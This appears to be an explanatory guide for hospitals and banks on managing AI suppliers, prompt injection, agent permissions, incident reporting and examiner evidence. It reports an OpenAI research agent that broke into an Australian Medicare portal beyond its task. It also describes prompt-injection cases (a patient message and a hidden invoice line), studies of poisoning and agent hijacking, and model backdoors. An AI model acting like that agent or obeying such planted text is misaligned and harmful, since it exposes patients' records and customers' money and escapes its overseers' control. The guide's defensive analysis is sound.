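|---|---|
| **0. Justify the use** | A written case from the doctors who want it, explaining why simpler software won't do, with costs and a risk level |
| **1. Assess the supplier** | Security audit and penetration test results; a list of the model's components, data sources and outside services; past incidents, including model failures |
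| **2. Agree the contract** | A signed BAA, service levels, and terms on training, updates, incidents and exit |
| **3. Install and test** | A threat model; results from a test system; accuracy on the hospital's own records; staff training records |
| **4. Monitor** | Error rates by patient group; release notes and the supplier's own test results for every update |
| **5. Respond to incidents** | A procedure for returning to an earlier model; records of a joint exercise; an analysis of the cause after each incident |
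| **6. End the relationship** | A complete export in an open format; a certificate of destruction that covers backups, logs and any model containing the hospital's data |

The risk level from phase 0 determines how much of this is worth doing. The council rates a tool as medium risk if people review all its outputs, and as high risk if it substantially influences important decisions. The summariser could start as medium risk and become high risk once busy doctors stop opening the full record, so the group should measure how often they open it.

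The council warns that an update can add AI to software the hospital already owns, so existing products need the same review as new ones. It also warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so staff should check the settings after each one.

A certificate of destruction is weak evidence that a supplier has deleted a hospital's data, because the hospital can't inspect the supplier's backups. The guide is voluntary, and the council gives no data on whether hospitals that follow it have fewer incidents.

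### An AI supplier's open database

Serviceaide, a California company that sells AI-based support software, held patient data for Catholic Health, a hospital network in western New York. From 19 September to 5 November 2024, one of its databases was open to the public internet. Serviceaide discovered this on 15 November, and in May 2025 it reported to HHS that the exposure affected 483,126 people. The data varied by person and included Social Security numbers, diagnoses, prescriptions and some passwords. Serviceaide found no sign that anyone had copied the data but couldn't rule it out.

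The control that failed was an ordinary restriction on database access, and nothing in the public account suggests that an AI model malfunctioned. A scan for databases reachable from the internet would probably have found this one within days. A hospital could also have asked in phase 0 why a support tool needed clinical details about nearly half a million people.

A liability limit may cover little of the cost of a breach of that size. If a hospital paid its AI supplier $200,000 a year, Anthropic's standard limit would come to about 41 cents per affected patient, which could be less than the cost of posting each one a letter. OpenAI's would come to about $2.07 per patient.

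### Validating a model the bank can't open

Banks buy fraud and credit scores from suppliers that often keep the code, training data and method secret. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies accept that a bank may not receive these but say the principles of model risk management still apply. Good practice is for the bank to learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, then monitor its results. The bank should also document and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its business. Its own staff or outside experts can validate the model.

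The bank therefore has to use outcome testing to make up for much of what it can't inspect. Suppose a supplier advertises that its model catches 90% of fraud, but the model catches only 140 of 200 confirmed frauds in the bank's past payments. If the true rate were 90%, the model would catch between 172 and 188 in about 95% of such tests, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The bank should test on recent payments, because the supplier may have trained the model on older ones that its customers shared.

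This kind of test can't show why the model fails, or whether it has a backdoor. If the supplier won't provide even a summary of its training data, the bank can limit how it uses the score, for example by having staff review payments before declining them. The same test works for any product whose answers the bank can later check, including the generative models that SR 26-2 excludes.

### What DORA adds

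For the bank's Frankfurt subsidiary, the law requires much of this. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services, including hosted AI models, and supervisors collect the register every year. It must identify which contracts support critical or important functions, and list the main subcontractors for those contracts.

Every contract must specify where the supplier will process and store data, how the firm gets its data back, and what help the supplier gives after an incident. For critical or important functions, the firm and its supervisors also need unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and the supplier must continue the service during a transition period. Anthropic's standard terms, which provide for one audit a year on agreed details and 30 days' notice of termination, would probably not meet these requirements. The subsidiary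 would have to negotiate an addendum before using the model for a function such as payment screening.

DORA also lets EU authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. The authorities can inspect a critical supplier and fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to cooperate, for up to six months. Their first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although a bank may use their models through a cloud company on the list.

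### A hosted model or one run in-house

The alternative is an open-weight model, which the hospital group can download and run on servers it controls.

| Risk | Hosted model | Open-weight model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier keeps or reads records | Limited by contract and settings | Removed, if the system sends nothing out |
| The supplier changes or withdraws the model | Remains | Removed, because the group has its own copy |
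| Intruders break into the servers | Moves largely to the supplier, but a stolen hospital password still works | Stays with the group |
| Late security updates or too little capacity | Moves to the supplier | Stays with the group |
| Someone has tampered with the weights | The group can't check | The group can scan files and verify signatures, but may miss a backdoor |
| The summary is wrong | Remains | Remains |

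A group with its own security team and a well-run secure environment has good reason to choose the in-house model, especially for whole patient records. A small clinic probably doesn't, because a neglected server on its premises is a greater risk than a large supplier keeping logs for 30 days.

### Many institutions, few suppliers

Hospitals that each make a sensible choice of supplier can still create a shared risk if they all choose the same one. Suppose 20 hospitals run separate systems, each with a 5% chance of a serious outage in a given year. On average, one hospital a year has an outage, and its neighbours can take some of its patients. If all 20 use one supplier with the same 5% chance, the average is unchanged, but all 20 have an outage together about once every 20 years. A more reliable supplier, with a 2% chance, would cut the average to 0.4 hospitals a year, but an outage would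 still affect all 20 at once, leaving no unaffected neighbour among them to take patients.

In February 2024, a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, an outside supplier though not of AI, disrupted US healthcare. The company processed about 15 billion medical transactions a year, including insurance claims and pharmacy payments. Criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, then encrypted the company's systems. The breach affected about 193 million people. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94% of hospitals reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care.

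AI adds dependencies that are harder to see. A bank might buy its fraud alerts and its customer chatbot from two companies that both rely on the same underlying model, so one outage or faulty update would affect both. DORA requires firms to assess, before signing a contract, how hard it would be to replace a supplier of a critical function. The bank should therefore ask each supplier which models and cloud companies it relies on, and choose a backup supplier that doesn't rely on the same ones.

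## Limiting what a deployed assistant or agent can do

The harm a model can do depends on what a hospital or bank connects it to, however carefully they chose the model. A summariser that only returns text can mislead a doctor. An assistant that can also open records and send messages can disclose those records, and an agent with access to accounts can pay the wrong people. Hospitals and banks therefore have to limit what each system can do when its output is wrong or an outsider has influenced it.

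### Instructions hidden in a message or an invoice

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. Suppose the hospital group turns its summariser into an assistant that reads patients' messages, looks up records and replies. One message asks about a prescription, then tells the assistant to include another named patient's latest test results. If the assistant complies and nobody checks the reply, the sender receives that patient's results without having to break into the hospital's systems.

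The bank's payment agent has the same problem with invoices. An invoice might contain a line, in white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has a new bank account. A clerk would not see the line, but the software that extracts the text would pass it to the model.

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a clerk enters a surname, a well-written program sends it to the database separately from the command, so the database stores it as a name even if it reads like a command. A language model has no such separate input. The hospital's standing instructions, the doctor's question and the patient's message reach it as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can affect what it writes next. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts priority. These measures make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but the priority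 is a learned tendency that software doesn't enforce.

A model also can't ignore every instruction in a document. If a referral letter asks the ward to repeat a potassium test on Monday, a good summary must include that request. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the wording often reveals neither. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, so they should design systems to limit its consequences.

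### Tests on medical advice

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in Nature Communications in October 2025, measured how far malicious instructions can change medical advice. The researchers gave language models summaries of 200 real hospital discharge notes and asked them to advise on COVID-19 vaccination, suggest a drug, and list the tests the patient needed. They then added a malicious instruction to each task and compared the answers. In the drug task, the dangerous combination was ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Taking the two together can cause serious bleeding.

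| Model | Recommended the vaccine | Suggested the dangerous combination | Recommended an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 4% | 0.5% → 81% | 25% → 89% |
| GPT-4o | 88% → 6% | 1% → 61% | 30% → 94% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% → 2.5% | 3% → 86% | 36% → 96% |
| Llama-2 7B | 94% → 0% | 1.5% → 97% | 39% → 78% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model | 36% → 12% | 2.5% → 11% | 6.5% → 17% |

The medical model's advice changed least on drugs and scans, but only because it was bad at following instructions in general. The newer GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, and the newer Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models. The researchers point out that the basic design of these models has stayed the same. Another plausible reason is that models that follow instructions better also follow malicious ones better.

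The second attack fine-tuned models on harmful answers, a form of data poisoning. GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 20% of patients after this training, compared with 99.5% after the same training on clean answers. The change was hard to detect from the model's scores on three sets of medical questions. The poisoned versions scored lower than the clean ones in six of nine comparisons and higher in the other three. The largest drop was 6.5 percentage points, which is probably more than chance. But a hospital that had only the poisoned model would see a score of 61% and have no clean version to compare it with.

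Asking another model to check the answers did not help either, as GPT-4's accuracy at telling clean answers from malicious ones was below 1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the figure may cover only the malicious answers. Rewording the prompt before the model read it lowered the malicious instructions' success rate by an average of 33 percentage points for GPT-4o, but only 6 for Llama-3.3.

For the prompt attack, the researchers assumed that the attacker could edit the hidden instructions a tool's operator writes, which a patient can't do. The results therefore show how much a malicious instruction can change a model's advice once the model accepts it, but not how often a model would accept one from a patient's message. The researchers recommend letting users see all the prompts in tools built by outside firms.

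*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested injections during simulated conversations with patients. The injections succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations with three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In five conversations with each of three larger, newer models, they succeeded every time on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the models, but they show that the newer ones were not immune.

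### Tests on agents that handle money

For agents, the more important risk is that an injection will make them act. AgentDojo, a widely used test, puts an agent in simulated workplaces, including a bank, and hides instructions in the material the agent reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US AI Safety Institute in January 2025, reports the institute's tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but new attacks designed for that model raised the figure to 81%. A low attack success rate on a published test may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried hard enough to attack the agent.

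The average success rate also rose from 57% to 80% when the institute tried each attack 25 times instead of once. These figures are not specific to the banking tasks, and the companies have since replaced all the commercial models in these studies with newer ones. The bank should run similar tests on the model and tools it plans to use, and repeat them after every update.

### Why filters are not enough

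A filter scans incoming text for planted instructions and blocks whatever looks suspicious. Suppose it has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others. Its chance of stopping all of 200 attempts is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With a filter that stopped 99.9% of attempts, the attacker would still have an 18% chance.

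Real attempts are not independent. If the filter recognises a message, sending it 200 times does little to help the attacker. But an attacker who can see which versions fail can keep changing the wording, and may then do better than the calculation suggests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

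Filters also block legitimate text. If the hospital group receives 5,000 patient messages a day and the filter wrongly holds 1% of them, staff must read 50 held messages a day, some of which may be urgent. Filters are still worth having because they are inexpensive and stop crude attacks. But the group should assume that some injections will get through and design the rest of the system accordingly.

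### Permissions that the model can't change

The most useful limits are enforced by ordinary software outside the model. For example, a payment system can reject any payment above $2,000, whatever the model writes. A prompt instruction forbidding such payments is less reliable because other text in the model's input can affect whether the model follows it.

The first step is to limit the assistant's access rights. Developers often give an assistant one account that can open every record, because this is easy to set up. An attacker who injects an instruction can then reach a million notes. If the assistant works with the rights of the doctor using it, it can reach only the records that doctor may open. Those may still cover several hundred patients, so the group should narrow the rights further to fit the task. While the assistant handles one patient's message, it should be able to open only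 that patient's record. A request for another patient's test results then fails even if the model tries to carry it out.

The assistant should also be read-only by default, so that it can draft a reply or a change to the record but a member of staff has to send or save it. This protects the integrity of the records but not their confidentiality. An assistant that can read a record and contact outside websites can leak what it reads, so the group should also block outside connections that the task doesn't need.

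The payment agent has to act, so the bank needs to keep untrusted text away from the part that can move money. It could divide the work like this:

1. A first model sees only the clerk's request and writes a plan. It never reads the invoice.
2. A second model reads the invoice but has no access to any other system. It can return only the supplier number, invoice number, amount and due date.
3. Ordinary software checks these values against the purchase order. It takes the bank account from the customer's existing supplier records, never from the invoice.
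4. The payment system carries out the plan if the values pass.

The hidden line about a new bank account now has no effect, because no step accepts an account number from the invoice. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a more general version of this arrangement that also tracks where each piece of information came from. This version completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That reduction seems acceptable for payments. The method helps the summariser less, because a summary is free text and could still include a false statement planted in a letter.

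Transaction limits reduce the damage from anything that gets past these controls. A limit of $2,000 on each payment is not enough when the agent can make 50 payments a minute, so the bank also needs limits on the total paid per hour and to each supplier. With an hourly limit of $20,000, an agent that goes wrong and makes $2,000 payments at that rate would reach the limit in 12 seconds and then stop.

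Logs should record who made each request, which documents the system read, what it tried to do, and which attempts the software refused. Records of refused attempts are particularly useful because they can reveal a problem before it causes harm. The log can usually refer to documents by number instead of copying them.

### When human approval works

Under the OCC's framework, people either approve each action in advance or supervise the system while it runs. Supervision requires what Morrison Foerster calls the "practical ability to intervene", which depends mainly on time. Without an hourly limit, the payment agent running at full speed can make 150 payments, worth up to $300,000, if its supervisor takes three minutes to notice a problem and stop it.

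Supervision suits actions that staff can easily reverse, such as putting a payment on hold, while approval suits those they can't, such as sending money abroad. According to Quartz (2026), examiners already ask banks in routine inspections what technical limits they place on their models, how human review works, and whether they can shut a system down in an emergency.

Approval usually becomes routine because of volume. Suppose the agent prepares 10,000 payments a month and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 333 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. If one payment in 2,000 is wrong, an employee who checks 100 a day will find a wrong one about once a month. After weeks of correct payments, many people would start clicking "approve" without looking.

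In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of automatic warnings about prescriptions. Many of those decisions were correct because the warning didn't matter for that patient, but people who often see irrelevant warnings also learn to dismiss important ones.

The bank can keep approval meaningful by requiring it less often. If it requires approval only for payments above $5,000, new suppliers and changed bank details, it might have 300 requests to check each month, which would take ten hours. Separate software has to decide which payments need approval, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may not ask for it.

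The approval screen should also show the exact amount, the account that will receive the money, the account on file, and the original invoice. If it shows only the agent's explanation, it may repeat the attacker's false claim that the supplier has changed banks. The approval should apply only to the details shown, so that any later change requires a new approval.

A bank can check whether its approvers are paying attention by adding 20 fake bad payments a month to the payments they review, with a safeguard that stops the fake ones from going through. If the approvers catch 19, the control is working. If they catch only 12, the bank should reduce their workload or change the screen before it lets the agent do more.

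### An agent that breached a Medicare portal

An agent can also exceed its authority without any planted instruction. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that an OpenAI research team asked an agent in June 2026 to research public spending on medicine. This internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

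Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept access. As of 24 September, Australian investigators had also found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information, but their investigation was not finished.

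The known direct harm was therefore small, but the Australian government took almost three months to find out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing past agent activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
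| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI recorded the breach, but another 29 days passed before the email. The government then took more than a week to let the prime minister's office know. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access, which it said happened during internal training and evaluation, and for its response. On 6 October, it conceded it had botched the handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

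These accounts describe an ordinary research task and mention no outside attacker, so a filter for planted instructions would have had nothing to detect. Limiting the agent to its user's access rights inside OpenAI would not have protected a server in Australia either. The most direct control would have been a list of approved websites and permitted actions, enforced by the network rather than the agent.

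Requiring the agent to stop and report when it was denied access might also have helped. It had already failed to get restricted data from another agency, and an alert at that point could have led someone to stop it. Hospitals can use the same rule internally. An assistant that can't open a psychiatric record should stop and report this rather than look for a copy in a backup or a shared folder. The software should then block further attempts and alert a named person immediately, because a later review of the logs might not find the breach for weeks.

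## Reporting incidents and showing examiners that controls work

Whoever receives such an alert has to stop the damage and work out whether the law requires a report to a regulator or to the people affected. Most reporting rules were written for stolen files and crashed systems, and some AI failures fit them badly.

### Which AI failures are reportable

Exposed records are the clearest case for reporting. In *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, Pape (2026) reports that a bank employee put customer records into an AI tool the bank had not approved. The bank says it contacted the tool's supplier in time to keep the records out of any training. That may have limited the harm, but the data had still left the bank. Under 2005 guidance, US banks should tell their regulator as soon as possible about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.

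If the same thing happened at a hospital, the hospital would have to treat it as a breach under HIPAA unless it could show a low probability that the information had been compromised. The hospital must consider at least four factors: what the information was and how easily it identifies patients, who received it, whether they actually obtained or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. Properly encrypted data are exempt if the key is safe.

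A model that reveals its training data is harder to classify. Suppose a tester at the hospital group gets the summariser to reproduce a former patient's notes. The tester had permission and nobody else saw the output, so the test itself is probably not a breach. But if 300 doctors have used the summariser for six months, it may already have disclosed notes to people who had no right to see them. HIPAA's text does not settle when such a weakness becomes a disclosure. The group should search its logs for outputs that match training notes. If it has deleted those logs, it will struggle to show that the probability of compromise is low.

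Tampering with a model may not count as a HIPAA breach, because the definition covers acquiring, accessing, using and disclosing information but not altering it. An intruder who opened patient records on the way to the model would trigger the presumption of a breach, but a backdoor inside a downloaded model might not, because it can arrive without anyone seeing a record. The group would still have to respond to the backdoor and document it as a "security incident". The GDPR also counts unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach, but this covers altered weights only if the weights are personal data.

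The rules differ most on harmful errors that involve no intruder. HIPAA's breach rule doesn't cover a wrong prediction, and an incident under New York's Part 500 must involve an act or attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system, or to disrupt or misuse it. The US bank rule does cover accidents, and the agencies gave a failed system upgrade as an example. DORA covers unplanned events that compromise the security of a firm's systems. That can include an accidental outage, but it is unclear whether it includes bad scores from a model running as built.

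If the deterioration predictor is a medical device and may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report the death to FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. The hospital normally reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Causation will often be uncertain. If a patient dies after the predictor gave a low score, clinicians have to judge whether an alert would have led them to act differently.

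### The deadlines

| Rule | What triggers it | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HIPAA** (45 CFR 164.404–408) | Breach of unsecured health information | Patients: without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery. HHS at the same time if 500 or more people are affected, and the media if more than 500 live in one state | Smaller breaches: HHS within 60 days of the end of the year |
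| **US bank rule** (12 CFR 53 for national banks) | Actual or likely material disruption of services to many customers, a major business line or financial stability | Federal regulator: as soon as possible, at most 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened | No fixed date |
| **New York Part 500** (500.17) | Incident that requires notice to another authority, is likely to harm operations materially, or puts ransomware in a material part of the systems | State regulator: at most 72 hours after the company determines that it has occurred | Updates as facts change; 24 hours after any ransom payment |
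| **DORA** (Delegated Regulation 2025/301) | Major technology incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month after the last intermediate one |
| **GDPR** (Articles 33–34) | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Privacy regulator: within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible | Affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
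| **EU AI Act** (Article 73) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Once a causal link is reasonably likely, at most 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report can follow an incomplete first one |

The reporting rule in the AI Act row should have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. For AI that is itself a medical device, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law has its own deadlines for reporting deaths and injuries. The GDPR row may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the limit to 96 hours and apply it only to high-risk breaches.

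When a deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. The American bank and New York deadlines start when the organisation determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation postpones them. HIPAA's starts on the day the organisation knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A business associate also has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, so the contract should set a shorter limit.

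### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the bank's parent company also owns a New York health insurer, and the bank, its Frankfurt subsidiary and the insurer all run their fraud models on one shared system.

| Hour | What happens | Reporting consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An analyst notices that payments with one odd reference code always score as safe. The model's weights don't match the approved fingerprint. All three companies learn of this at once | DORA's 24 hours begin |
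| 1 | Staff switch the model off and use fixed rules, which delay a fifth of card payments | The bank starts to assess the disruption |
| 5 | Logs show that someone with a stolen password replaced the weights nine days ago and opened a folder of claims from 40,000 insurance members | HIPAA's 60 days begin for the insurer |
| 6 | Frankfurt classifies the incident as major, because an intruder reached systems behind a critical service and may have taken data | First DORA report due by hour 10 |
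| 9 | Frankfurt sends it to BaFin | Intermediate report due by hour 81 |
| 12 | The bank determines that the delays are a material disruption. The insurer determines that it has a reportable incident | OCC notice due by hour 48; New York notice due by hour 84 |
| 30 | The team finds coded payments of Frankfurt customers in the same folder | GDPR notice due by hour 102, unless a risk to those customers is unlikely |
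| Day 60 | The insurer has notified its members, HHS and, where required, the media | Last possible day under HIPAA |

The AI Act requires no report here because fraud detection is not on its high-risk list. Its 15-day reporting limit could apply if an intruder altered a credit-scoring model in Frankfurt in 2028 and the model began illegally rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity.

The first report is due before the group knows who the intruder was or how much they took. It should contain only what staff have confirmed and mark the rest as unknown. All the reports should draw on one shared log of facts, or BaFin and the OCC may receive different accounts of the same incident.

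### Recovering a compromised model

Restarting the server would reload the altered weights. Recovery also has to cover the data, the settings and the decisions the model influenced.

1. **Isolate the model.** Staff disconnect it from payments, records and messages, cancel its passwords and access keys, and stop any scheduled retraining. Otherwise the system could train its next version on tampered data overnight.
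2. **Preserve the evidence.** Before repairing anything, they copy the weights, settings, prompts, retrieved documents, software list and logs, and record a hash of each. For a language model they also save the exact version and its randomness settings, because the same prompt may not produce the same answer twice. With a hosted model, zero data retention reduces the number of exposed copies but also leaves the supplier with less evidence to hand over.
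3. **Return to a trusted version.** The team picks one that predates the tampering. It compares the file with a fingerprint stored elsewhere, then tests it on trusted records and on the inputs that went wrong. The stolen password has to stop working first, or the intruder can replace the weights again.
4. **Retrain if the data were affected.** The team uses its provenance records to find and remove the bad data, then starts again from a clean model, since further training may not remove a backdoor.

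In the example, the intruder replaced the weights directly. If the training data are intact, the bank can skip the fourth step and restore a version at least ten days old.

Restoring an older version doesn't help if the model reveals its training data, because that version was probably trained on the same notes. The group has to restrict access or retrain on data with fewer identifiers. Restoring the model also doesn't retrieve stolen weights.

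The bank also has to review nine days of decisions, or 18 million payments if it scores 2 million a day. It can score them all again with the trusted version and investigate only those where the two versions' results differ. If the results differ for one payment in 10,000, investigators have 1,800 cases to check. A hospital would similarly need to review patients whom the predictor had wrongly rated as safe, starting with those still on the wards.

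### What examiners can ask to see

On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI guide for state examiners. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the guide also covers generative AI, which federal guidance on model risk leaves out. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations for documentation, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

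An institution that wants to be ready for such questions could keep six kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventory** | Every AI system, its owner, supplier, permitted uses, data and fallback | Which systems can start a payment? |
| **Risk grade** | The grade, the reasons for it and the date of the last review | Did the grade change when the model gained the power to freeze accounts? |
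| **Test results** | The version, data, limits set in advance, results and failures | Did anyone test the version now in use? |
| **Access logs** | Who or what opened which data, and refused attempts | Could a contractor still log in after leaving? |
| **Approvals** | Who approved the release or change, and on what evidence | Did the approver see the failed test? |
| **Exceptions** | Each departure from policy, its reason, owner and expiry date | How many temporary exceptions are more than a year old? |

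The bank in the example has a national charter, so the OCC examines it instead of a state agency, but the records would be much the same. The OCC's examiner framework (2026) includes documentation, testing and internal audit. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document each system's purpose before deployment and again after a material change, and include exceptions, incidents and customer compensation in its internal reports. Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such guidance closely even when it isn't binding.

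Examiners will want evidence as well as policies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) expects them to check AI as they already check IT, by asking who owns each control, where it operates, what tests show and whether the bank has fixed known problems. It warns that narrative explanations will not be enough. For example, if a policy requires staff to review access rights every quarter, the evidence would be a dated list of accounts that shows who checked it and which accounts they closed. If a bank has recorded no exceptions for a year, its controls may have worked perfectly, but an examiner would have good reason to suspect that staff are not recording exceptions.

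Old records may not prove anything about current risks. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that, according to New York's regulator, the launch of powerful new AI models can require an updated risk assessment. A company may therefore need to revise last year's assessment even if it hasn't changed its own systems.

Hospitals have fewer routine inspections because HHS mostly investigates after a complaint or a breach. But a 2021 law requires HHS to consider an organisation's recognised security practices when deciding on penalties, if the organisation can show they were in place for the previous 12 months. Hospitals therefore need to start collecting this evidence before a breach occurs.

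### The cost of stronger HIPAA rules

Good records can prove that a control exists, but they don't show whether it prevents harm. HHS had to address that question when it proposed the stricter Security Rule in January 2025. It estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and about $6 billion in each of the next four, and that it would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7–16%.

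That range is a break-even point, which works like this:

break-even reduction = yearly cost of the rule / (people affected × cost per person)

HHS's calculation shows how effective the rule needs to be to break even, but it isn't evidence that the rule would be that effective. Suppose the rule costs $8 billion a year, breaches affect 100 million people, and each affected person represents $500 of harm. The total harm is $50 billion, so the rule breaks even if it prevents 16% of it. The formula doesn't measure how encryption or multi-factor authentication affects breaches. If the rule prevented only 2% of the harm, the country would spend $8 billion to avoid $1 billion of harm, and the break-even point would still be 16%.

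The effect would also be hard to confirm afterwards, because the yearly total depends heavily on whether one very large supplier, such as Change Healthcare, has a breach. A 10% improvement at ordinary hospitals could be undetectable against that variation.

The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. In December 2025, more than 100 health organisations, led by the hospital technology executives' association CHIME, urged HHS to withdraw it. They cited the burden of compliance and a conflict with the Trump administration's policy of deregulation, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026). The conflict with deregulation has no bearing on whether the safeguards work. The compliance burden is a more serious objection, especially for small hospitals, because money spent on compliance can't pay for nurses or for security measures that suit the hospital better.

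HHS has postponed the rule but not withdrawn it. It has not replied directly to the letter, but it had already argued in the proposal that most of the changes would spell out existing duties, that voluntary guides had not been instructive enough, and that organisations would need only the standard 180 days to comply, plus extra time to update some contracts.

The rule mostly restates existing duties but would still cost $9 billion, perhaps partly because many organisations don't meet those duties now. In HHS's audits of 2016 and 2017, only 14% of the providers and insurers it checked substantially met the duty to analyse their risks. If that is still typical, much of the cost is for overdue work. But better enforcement of the old rule might achieve some of the same benefit, which weakens the case for changing it. HHS's inspector general found in 2024 that those audits had covered only 8 of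 180 HIPAA requirements.

Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke think the most likely outcome is a substantially revised rule in July 2027, and the least likely is adoption of the original text.

### Whether compliance reduces breaches

The most impressive figures come from organisations that run certification schemes. HITRUST, which certifies the security of health organisations, reported that 99.41% of its certified environments had no breach in 2024, but it gave no comparison group. HHS receives roughly 700 reports of large breaches a year from several hundred thousand regulated organisations, which is a lower rate than HITRUST's 0.59%. The comparison is unfair to HITRUST because many of those organisations are tiny clinics that attract few attackers, but it shows that the 99.41% figure means little by itself.

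The UK government, which owns the Cyber Essentials certificate, says that organisations with the certificate's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But organisations that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, which may explain some of the difference.

Verizon, which sells compliance assessments, has reported that none of the breached companies it investigated over many years fully complied with the payment card security standard when they were breached. This evidence is partly circular, because investigators who look for a failure after a breach usually find one. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before criminals stole some 40 million card numbers from it.

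Independent studies have found smaller and more conditional effects. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson studied 2,386 US health organisations. Those that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures later, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure prompted the investment. This may be because organisations under pressure choose controls that an inspector will look for rather than controls that address their own weaknesses.

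In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Kwon and Johnson also examined hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, which included a security risk analysis. They found fewer external breaches soon afterwards, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental internal breaches rose at first and fell later. Staff may have made more mistakes while getting used to new procedures, or they may have noticed and reported more of the mistakes they were already making.

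*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) found that having more security products did not by itself reduce hospital breaches either. The benefit depended on whether a hospital built the products into its daily work or adopted them mainly for show. All three studies observed hospitals instead of assigning controls at random, so differences in management could explain some of the results. Hospitals with better monitoring also detect more breaches, which can make their security look worse than it is.

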